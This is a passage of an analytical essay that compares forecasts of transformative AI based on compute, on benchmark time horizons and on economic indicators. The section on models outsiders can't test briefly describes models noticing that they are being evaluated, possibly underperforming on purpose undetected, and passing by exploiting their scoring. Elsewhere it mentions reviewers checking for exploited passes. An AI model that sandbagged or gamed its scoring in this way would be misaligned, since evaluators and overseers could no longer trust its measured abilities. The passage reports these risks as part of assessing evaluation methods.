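Forecasters, however, care about ability, which is not the same as loss. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did no better than guessing. Above that, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points in accuracy. On the hardest problems of MATH, a high-school competition benchmark, the gain was about 17 points, with far more scatter. On both benchmarks, newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute. Many of the best models are missing from the comparison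 because there were no compute estimates for them.

Scores are flat below 10^24 FLOP and rise above it, so the small models' scores alone could not have shown when the rise would begin. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, likewise says that performance tends to improve predictably once a task has begun to respond to scale, but that compute cannot predict when AI will match a skilled human at every cognitive task.

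Better algorithms and data might also matter more than scale. Holders of the compute-first view reply that many successful algorithms existed for decades but became competitive only when researchers had the hardware to run them, and that the most useful new algorithms are mostly ways to use more compute. Developers can also increasingly use compute to generate data. Compute has a standard unit, unlike ideas or data quality, which makes it convenient to measure but isn't evidence that it causes progress.

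Reasoning models, which use much more inference compute before they answer, complicate the premise further. *GATE* accounts for this by converting between inference and training compute. In one of its examples, a hundred times more inference compute is equivalent to ten times more training compute. The conversion works only over a few orders of magnitude, and a forecaster who counts only training compute will miss the effect of added inference. A later section examines whether the link between training compute and capability has weakened since 2024.

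### Compute is visible in advance

A developer can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately. Larger projects take longer and involve more outsiders. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about half a year to buy up to $1 billion of chips, one or two years to build a data center that costs around $3 billion, and two or three years to build the largest sites and the power plants that supply them. Building a chip factory from scratch takes four or five years. These delays set a rough ceiling on the compute available two years from now.

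Estimates of the upper limit on compute are already quite detailed. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* shows that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

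It is much harder to predict how the owners will divide that compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and serving users each account for about a third of AI's power demand. A company could shift a large amount of capacity into one training run without building anything new. Forecasters may also get little notice of new data centers, since xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days.

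### Compute is costly to fake

Forecasters usually leave implicit the premise that compute is harder to fake than benchmark scores. A developer can train for a benchmark cheaply, but it has to pay for a hundred thousand chips, and the cost of training a frontier model has grown 3.5-fold a year. Large sites also need hundreds of megawatts, which electricity companies have to plan for, so a false announcement would be hard to sustain for long.

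This protects against exaggeration much better than against concealment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

### How fast compute can keep growing

Training compute has grown 5-fold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. Davidson's equation gives almost exactly this rate. Spending grew 3.5-fold a year and chips' computation per dollar grew 1.49-fold, which together make 5.2-fold annual growth. Most of the growth has come from higher spending, so it could slow quickly if investors lost interest.

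Training compute cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and training compute grows twice as fast. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a frontier training run used about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI capacity while it was under way. At these growth rates, that share doubles every year. Epoch AI's earlier study of the limits on scaling assumed that one company could obtain between 10 and 40 percent of the supply. The share would pass 10 percent in 2027 and 40 percent in 2029, and after that training compute could grow no faster than chip supply. Longer training runs would postpone this somewhat.

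The same study examined whether growth of 4-fold a year could physically last until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four possible limits would allow.

| Limit | Available by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
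| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | No fixed supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is a limit because training steps must run one after another, and each takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share the work. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

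Power is likely to run short first as training runs grow. Consider a run that needs 5,000 times the computation of Llama 3.1 405B, which drew 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times more energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to halve the power needed, and training to last 3 times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1 405B, or roughly 6 gigawatts. A later estimate by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute was 4 to 16 gigawatts. The largest AI data centers in late 2026 are approaching 1 gigawatt, so a developer would have to build one several times larger or link sites in different regions.

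In 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest models of 2030 would take 1,000 times the compute of 2025's leading models, on clusters costing about $200 billion. It saw no single compelling reason for the trend to break before then, although it named investor sentiment, regulation and supply bottlenecks as possible causes. Money and patience are likely to run out long before computation reaches its physical limit. *GATE* puts that limit at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year for the whole world, based on the heat the planet could shed. This is nine orders of magnitude above the 2030 training run.

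Longer lead times could slow the growth of compute. If every tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year to the wait between planning a project and seeing its returns, investors must wait longer and longer for feedback. On that assumption, Epoch AI moved its projected date for a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. The slowdown has not yet appeared in the leading laboratories' budgets. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

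A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, around the time the supply of natural text also runs out. A tenfold increase, which now takes about 17 months, would then take four to six years. A forecast made with Cotra's method would depend heavily on whether the compute requirement was just below or just above the largest training run possible in 2030.

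## The case for forecasting from measured capability

Forecasts based on compute need an estimate of how much computation transformative AI would take, and estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. Other forecasts start from what AI systems can already do and extrapolate from how quickly benchmark results have improved. The main measurements come from METR and Epoch AI's benchmarking team.

The basic argument is that AI changes the world through what it does. A model that can break into a well-defended network or run a research project matters regardless of what it cost to train or whether its developer has ever sold access to it. A capability score also reflects the combined effect of every cause of progress, including better algorithms, better data and more inference compute, so nobody has to estimate their separate contributions. When reasoning models arrived in late 2024, for instance,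 anyone who ran a hard science or mathematics benchmark on OpenAI's o1 could see the jump.

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argues that a model that does well on a benchmark without cheating can do tasks like those in it, and that people should be careful about inferring more. Forecasters of transformative AI must also assume that scores will keep following a known trend, and that the tasks resemble the work that would transform an economy, which *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes using data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google.

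### How METR measures a time horizon

Models from a few years ago score zero on a test hard enough to challenge this year's models, so no ordinary benchmark covers the whole history of language models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's solution, which places easy and hard tasks on one scale by how long a skilled human needs to complete them.

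The first step is to time people. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, which take a person from a second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it usually uses an expert's estimate. The professionals average about five years of experience, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers, because they don't know the project and someone who did would usually be faster.

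Next, each model attempts each task several times inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and returns their results to it. A program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers then look for passes that a model got by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which success falls from near 100 percent for short tasks toward zero for long ones. METR (2026), in an analysis of its own modelling choices, gives the formula:

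P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

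Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes 80 percent of half-hour tasks and a third of 32-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 2 on the long ones, so the odds fall by a factor of 8 as the length rises by a factor of 64. Since 8 is the square root of 64, β is 0.5. The odds become even when they have fallen from 4 to 1 by a factor of 4, which takes a 16-fold increase in length. The time horizon is therefore 16 times half an hour, or 8 hours, even though the model was not tested on any 8-hour tasks. The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon of only half an hour. METR fits the curve to all its tasks at once, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones.

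An 8-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. When models complete a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a model with an 8-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance on every 8-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

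### How Epoch AI fits its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does without human times and uses only benchmark scores, in an equation of the same shape:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Only the scores are known, so Epoch AI estimates all the other quantities together by finding the values that best reproduce the scores. For example, if one model gets 73 percent on a benchmark and another gets 27 percent, the equation puts their capabilities 2/α units apart. Few models have scores on every benchmark, but neighboring benchmarks share enough models to connect old models with new ones that never took the same test.

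These estimates determine only relative distances. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every α. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning capability scores of 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. The record has been rising by 14 points a year, which is 70 percent of the distance between those two models. The scores have no absolute meaning, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80.

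### From a trend to a date

In March 2025, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues put the best models' time horizon at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Progress has been faster since. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. As a rough check, going from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months takes five doublings, or one about every four months.

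Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also set a new ECI record that month. It scored 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That gain equals about four months' progress at the trend rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon scored about the same, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two as topping the index.

Turning a time horizon into a forecast takes one line of arithmetic:

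months until the target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings beyond 27 hours. Models would reach it in nine or ten months at 3.6 months per doubling, or in about a year and a half at the older pace of seven months. In practice, forecasters adjust the trend by judgment. When Ajeya Cotra made her predictions in January 2026, the longest horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent growth looked faster, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she already considered this forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

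Such a forecast can tolerate large errors in the level of the horizon. If METR's figures were all double the true values, the forecast date would move by one doubling time, or 3.6 months. An error in the growth rate would matter much more, but the growth rate seems more reliable than the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) adjusted the human times in several ways. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and an error as large as the typical difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. This makes sense because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope would be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because the recorded times for long tasks would then be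 too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough for transformative AI, just as nobody knows how much compute would be enough. This applies even to what the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports of METR's measure. As with compute, fast growth reduces how much this uncertainty affects the forecast date. A 40-fold disagreement about the necessary horizon comes to 5.3 doublings, or 19 months at the present pace. Disagreement about whether any horizon on tidy software tasks would be enough is harder to convert into months.

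### When models outgrow the tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models complete nearly everything in it. METR's enlarged collection had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. By February 2026, METR was calling the collection "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). The time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are more than three and a half doublings apart, or 13 months of progress at the current pace. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

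With so few long tasks, the shape of the fitted curve also affects the horizon estimate. *How to game the METR plot* argues against drawing large conclusions about timelines from just 14 tasks. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours but received a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours. When METR's analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops to 50 percent at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower recent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise the 80 percent horizons by up to a factor of two.

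Epoch AI's benchmark developers find saturation less alarming. Burnham argues that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite fact about what models can do. He also thinks careful work can delay saturation. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out in late 2023, before reasoning models, and by his account wasn't really saturated until two years later. His colleague Tom Adamczewski accepts that harder benchmarks cost more to build. He expects people to pay, because knowing what AI can do becomes more important as AI gets more powerful, and the only unsaturated benchmark would be extremely valuable.

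Adamczewski's own project, MirrorCode, is an attempt to build a test whose difficulty can keep rising. A model gets the documentation of an existing program and a copy that it can run but not read, and must write a new program that behaves identically. The originals range from small utilities to a programming language of around 100,000 lines, and the benchmark could be extended to the largest software ever written. Even so, models had saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released. The hardest task they had definitely completed has a reference version of about 16,000 lines. Adamczewski estimated that an engineer without AI would need several weeks for it, but he stresses that this is a guess.

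Epoch AI's reply is more useful to someone who wants to know what AI can do than to someone who wants to know how fast it is improving. A saturated benchmark shows that models have passed a certain level and roughly when, but not how far beyond it they have gone. To continue the trend, forecasters have to link a new test to the old one, which can change the trend itself. When METR replaced and added tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models in the two calculations were mostly the same. That change is larger than any ErnestScribbler produced by reworking the human times.

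### Leaked tasks and better equipment

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's tasks or answers are included in a model's training data. METR keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private, and its analyst recalculated the horizons without the public ones. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10 percent in either direction. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of public tasks in machine-learning research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the analyst suspected that the drop was due to chance, since Opus 4.6 seems to be good at that type of task in general. Even if the analyst is wrong, a 40 percent cut equals less than three months of progress at the current pace.

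Unsolved problems offer better protection, because there is no answer to leak. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of mathematical questions that nobody had answered when it was written, each with a program that can check a proposed solution.

Training on tasks that resemble the test is much harder to rule out. Burnham points out that a laboratory might happen to buy a training environment that closely resembles a hidden benchmark. There is also a more general bias, because reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can check the result, and benchmark developers prefer such tasks for the same reason. METR's latest tests therefore include some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design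 new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon based on checkable tasks probably overstates how good models are at work that requires judgment, and it may overstate how fast they are improving at it.

Scores also depend on how evaluators equip a model. METR tries scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before the real test, but the choice of scaffold still affects the results. In January 2026, it compared its old testing software with a replacement from the UK AI Security Institute on the same tasks. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only the changes for the two OpenAI models were larger than chance would explain. A better scaffold might always exist, so a capability score is closer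 to a lower bound than to a measurement of everything the model could do.

Measured capability also depends on the budget for inference compute, so at least one input indicator is part of the measurement. Some MirrorCode runs used up to a billion tokens without finishing the hardest tasks, and Adamczewski's best guess was that a larger budget would have been enough for programs of around 100,000 lines. This weakens the claim that capability matters "whatever it cost". If a model can do a task for $100,000 but not for $1,000, its capability is a range of results at different prices, and a forecaster needs to know how much computation users will be able to afford.

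### Straight lines and curves

METR's time horizon and the ECI show nearly the same trend in AI progress, although on an ordinary chart the horizon rises faster and faster while the ECI rises steadily. Both equations subtract a difficulty from an ability, but in METR's the ability is log h, where h is the time horizon. If METR plotted log h instead of h, its trend would also be roughly straight. At the latest rates, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to about four ECI points.

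There is no good reason to treat either axis as the true scale of capability. If hours were the right unit, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Opus 4.6, at about twelve, would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5, which few people would believe. The exponential trend may even largely reflect how long tasks take people. If the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, steady gains in a model's ability will produce exponential growth in its time horizon. The ECI also depends on a convention, since the distance between a score of 50 percent and one of 90 percent depends on Epoch AI's assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve.

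Equal steps in the logarithm of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI depends on human time, without assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed that flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so at least part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could have come from the tasks rather than the models. The flat stretch probably can't explain all of the acceleration, because growth beyond one hour has remained faster than the original seven-month trend.

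Forecasters don't need a true scale if they state the target on the same axis as the trend. "When will a model complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person a month?" is a clear question however the chart is drawn. Claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down are less secure, because a different axis can reverse them. METR defends its exponential on the grounds that it fits the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. That fit supports extrapolating a few doublings ahead, but it is much weaker support for the ten or more that some forecasts of transformative AI require.

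### Models that outsiders can't test

Frontier models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. This is a serious problem for tests of whether a model behaves well. It is less obviously a problem for tests of ability, where most models seem to have little reason to underperform on purpose. If one did, its score would be too low, and METR's search for undeserved passes would not reveal it. A model that works out how its score is calculated may also pass without doing the task, so METR's reviewers check suspicious runs by hand.

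Developers also have unreleased models that are stronger than the ones they sell. METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and it warns against treating its list as a complete record of those. A constant delay between building a model and releasing it would make every published horizon a few months old without affecting the growth rate. But delays vary, and if developers began to hold back their best models for longer, measured progress would slow down even if progress inside the laboratories had not.

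AI developers sometimes give outside evaluators access to non-public information. Anthropic did so for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

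## The case for forecasting from economic data

Nobody knows how much compute, or how high a capability score, would be enough for transformative AI. Forecasters who use economic data avoid that problem if they define transformative AI by its economic effects. For example, if their threshold is world economic growth of 20 or 30 percent a year, they can compare it directly with the current growth rate.

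Proponents of forecasting from economic data regard it as harder to game than tests. A developer can train a model to do well on a benchmark, but customers stop paying for a model that doesn't help them. A benchmark also tends to give every question the same weight, while customers pay more for the abilities they find most useful. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) objected that computer scientists look at the growth of particular processes, such as computing speed, rather than at how much people value the results, which is what matters to an economy. Forecasters have looked for evidence of that value in national accounts, bond prices and AI companies' revenue.

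### Nordhaus's six tests

In a paper whose final version came out in 2021, Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, defined a "singularity" as economic growth above 20 percent a year and looked for signs of one in US statistics. He pointed out that cheap computing doesn't necessarily speed up an economy, because production also takes labor, energy and materials, and growth takes off only if information can replace them.

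Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms shift their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes by 1 percent. If it is above 1, firms respond to cheaper computing by buying so much more that its share of their spending rises. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and further improvements in computing eventually make almost no difference. The effect on growth follows from a standard formula:

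growth of production = s × growth of effective capital + (1 − s) × growth of labor

Effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its productivity, and s is capital's share of national income. If labor is constant and effective capital grows by 10 percent a year, production grows by 4 percent when s is 0.4 and by 8 percent when s is 0.8. Some of the extra production goes into new capital, so effective capital grows faster too. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital productivity rising by 10 percent a year, growth exploded after about 70 years. Wages rose faster and faster, even as workers' share of income shrank.

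He derived six tests from this model. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab later used three of them in its Transformation Tracker, the set of twelve economic series described earlier.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result for the US | In Stanford's tracker? |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | No: hard to estimate consistently |
| Rising productivity growth | No: growth peaked in the 1950s | Yes |
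| Rising capital share of income | Yes, but slowly | Yes |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to production | No: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | No: it could move either way |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes, but slowly | Yes |
| Rapid productivity growth that official statistics miss | No | Not yet: no regular estimates |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends to estimate when the singularity would arrive. In his simulation, growth passed 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passed 80 percent. The actual share was rising by 0.47 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

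These dates are less reliable than the tests themselves. They come from a straight-line projection, which is a poor fit for a process that speeds up in Nordhaus's own model. His data also end around 2015, before large language models existed. Nordhaus acknowledged that the tests can give false alarms too, since other inventions could raise productivity growth, and part of the rise in capital's share may come from housing or measurement errors. The tests are better suited to checking whether a transformation has started than to predicting when one will start.

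Nordhaus also examined consumer spending on 89 categories of goods and services since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending over time. If AI followed this pattern, it could become extremely capable and cheap while the rest of the economy grew only as fast as industries like hairdressing and house-building. Information technology was a partial exception, since its share of spending rose as its prices fell.

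### Twelve series, updated monthly

Besides Nordhaus's three surviving tests, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks growth in production, real interest rates, energy use and the network-adjusted capital share. This last measure is the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counted across the whole supply chain. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines were making machines with no human labor at any stage.

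To decide when a series is unusually high, the lab first fits a straight-line trend to it, usually from 1997 to 2019, and estimates how long departures from the trend tend to last. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019, assuming that the trend stopped at its 2010 level and only the usual fluctuations continued. If the latest one-year average is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated values, the lab calls it strong evidence of transformation. From the 80th to the 95th percentile is mild evidence, at or below the 20th is contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

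| Verdict, July 2026 | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; computing equipment's share of business equipment; software's share of software and R&D capital; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in production, in total factor productivity, in labor productivity and in energy use; network-adjusted capital share for electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
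| Contradictory | None |

If nothing had changed since 2010, about 20 percent of readings would still fall in the top two categories by chance, or two or three of the twelve series. Six actually do, which looks like more than luck, but three of the six measure the stock of software or computing equipment, so those three are not independent. Both strong verdicts are for long-running trends, which the lab counts on purpose.

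None of the six tracks production or productivity, and several would rise in any data-center boom. A rise in the network-adjusted shares would be harder to attribute to such a boom, but those shares are flat or slightly falling. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab had rated seven series neutral and three mild in May (*AI Economic Indicators*, 2026), so one series moved up a category in two months. The lab still saw "no decisive evidence of transformation" in November.

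National accounts record what people pay for a product, not what it is worth to them, so they could miss some of AI's benefits. To fill the gap, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab asks users how much money they would want in return for giving up generative AI. Their valuations rose between July 2025 and March 2026, then fell slightly by July. That doesn't look like explosive growth hidden from the national accounts either. But all these measures describe effects that have already happened, and firms are slow to reorganize around a new technology. Forecasters who want earlier warning from economic data have to look at the bets people are already making on the future.

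### What bond prices can reveal

Investors in long-term bonds make such a bet. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that their expectations about AI should show up in real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Lenders would therefore demand a higher return now, whether they expected AI to cause explosive growth (30 percent a year or more) or human extinction. A simple version of the standard formula is:

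r = ρ + δ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the annual risk of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ describes how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. With ρ at 1 percent, δ at zero and γ at 1, growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

The rest of the argument has two premises, that long-term real interest rates are not especially high and that financial markets are good at combining information. If both are true, transformative AI is probably not close. Chow and colleagues leave open the possibility that markets are badly underestimating AI, in which case anyone who expects transformative AI soon could profit by borrowing now or betting on higher rates.

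They tested the link between growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They call these correlations only suggestive, because the periods overlap, but they found similar results with survey forecasts from 89 countries. All this evidence comes from ordinary growth of a few percent a year, so applying it to growth of 30 percent a year relies heavily on the theory.

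Share prices might seem a more natural place to look, but they are harder to interpret. Explosive growth would raise companies' future profits and also the interest rate at which investors discount them, while extinction would make shares worthless. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, adds that people may buy AI shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI. High prices would then partly reflect fear of displacement instead of expected growth. (An AI system wrote everything in the paper except the preface.)

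Real rates have risen since the argument first appeared. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited a 30-year rate of 1.6 percent in May of that year. By March 2026 the rate was 2.75 percent. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin called that rate the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He attributed much of the increase since the pandemic to monetary policy, and thought borrowing by technology companies was probably adding to it. That borrowing would raise rates even if lenders expected nothing extraordinary from AI.

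How much a rate of 2.75 percent can rule out depends on how likely investors think AI is to cause explosive growth or extinction, and how soon. Suppose they see a 10 percent chance that one of these happens within 30 years. A bond that pays out in year 30 might be worth almost nothing to them in those cases, but it is worth as much as before in the other 90 percent. Its price should therefore fall by no more than 10 percent, which adds less than 0.4 percentage points to its annual yield. A 50 percent chance would add at most 2.4 points. A 50 percent chance within ten years could add about 7 points to the annual yield of a ten-year bond.

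Normal-looking interest rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't confidently expect a transformation within a decade, but they are compatible with a substantial chance of one within 30 years. Halperin similarly thinks rates can be evidence against growth of 10 or 30 percent soon, but that an expected rise to 5 percent would be hard to detect. The bond's maturity also matters. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* called a one-year real rate of 1.2 percent "utterly at odds" with AGI within 20 years, but a one-year bond can only reflect what investors expect over the next year.

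### Would rates rise at all?

A more serious objection is that expecting transformative AI might lower interest rates. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has published models that differ on whether rates would rise or fall. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that households with more wealth when transformative AI arrives will control more of the automated labor. In the model, households compete to invest before then, which raises interest rates substantially.

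His later paper concentrates on workers who expect to lose their wages and cannot invest in risky assets. They save heavily in safe assets, which drives down the safe interest rate. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the result that this rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, while the extra return on shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. Nordhaus, who founded these tests, also expected real interest rates to fall to zero as superintelligent capital accumulated. His prediction conflicts with the direction the Stanford tracker assigns to interest rates, one of its twelve series.

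Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues against Chow and colleagues that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mostly led to new products, such as treatments for aging, people might save more now to afford them later.

Yields on long-term US government bonds have fallen around major AI releases, which the simple theory does not predict. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the decline came around releases that led forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. If the standard model is right, good news about AI made investors expect slower consumption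 growth, or a lower chance of extinction or abundance. Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations, including the extra saving in Maresca's second model and the possibility that AI makes government debt safer by improving public finances.

The pattern may not be general. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) replicates the fall for closed models but finds that yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The cumulative effect across both kinds is hard to distinguish from zero. Bond investors seem to pay attention to AI, but until economists agree on whether good news about it should raise or lower yields, the level of interest rates is weak evidence about timelines.

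### Extrapolating revenue

Revenue is available much sooner than productivity statistics and is easier to interpret than bond yields. A simple argument that circulated among forecasters in early 2026 starts from Anthropic, whose revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to roughly $10 billion a year at the end of 2025. The argument then assumes that the leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. In this version, AGI means that AI research would slow down more if it lost the AI than if it lost the people. The date follows from one formula:

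years until target = log(target ÷ present revenue) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If revenue grows tenfold a year, it reaches $100 billion at the end of 2026, $1 trillion at the end of 2027 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028. The range for AGI-level revenue is very wide, but at this growth rate a hundredfold uncertainty in revenue adds only two years of uncertainty to the forecast date.

So far Anthropic is ahead of that schedule. Its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Tenfold growth from $10 billion would have put it at $68 billion by then. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that the figure had risen by $10 billion in a month. Two more monthly increases of that size would take it just past $100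 billion by the end of the year.

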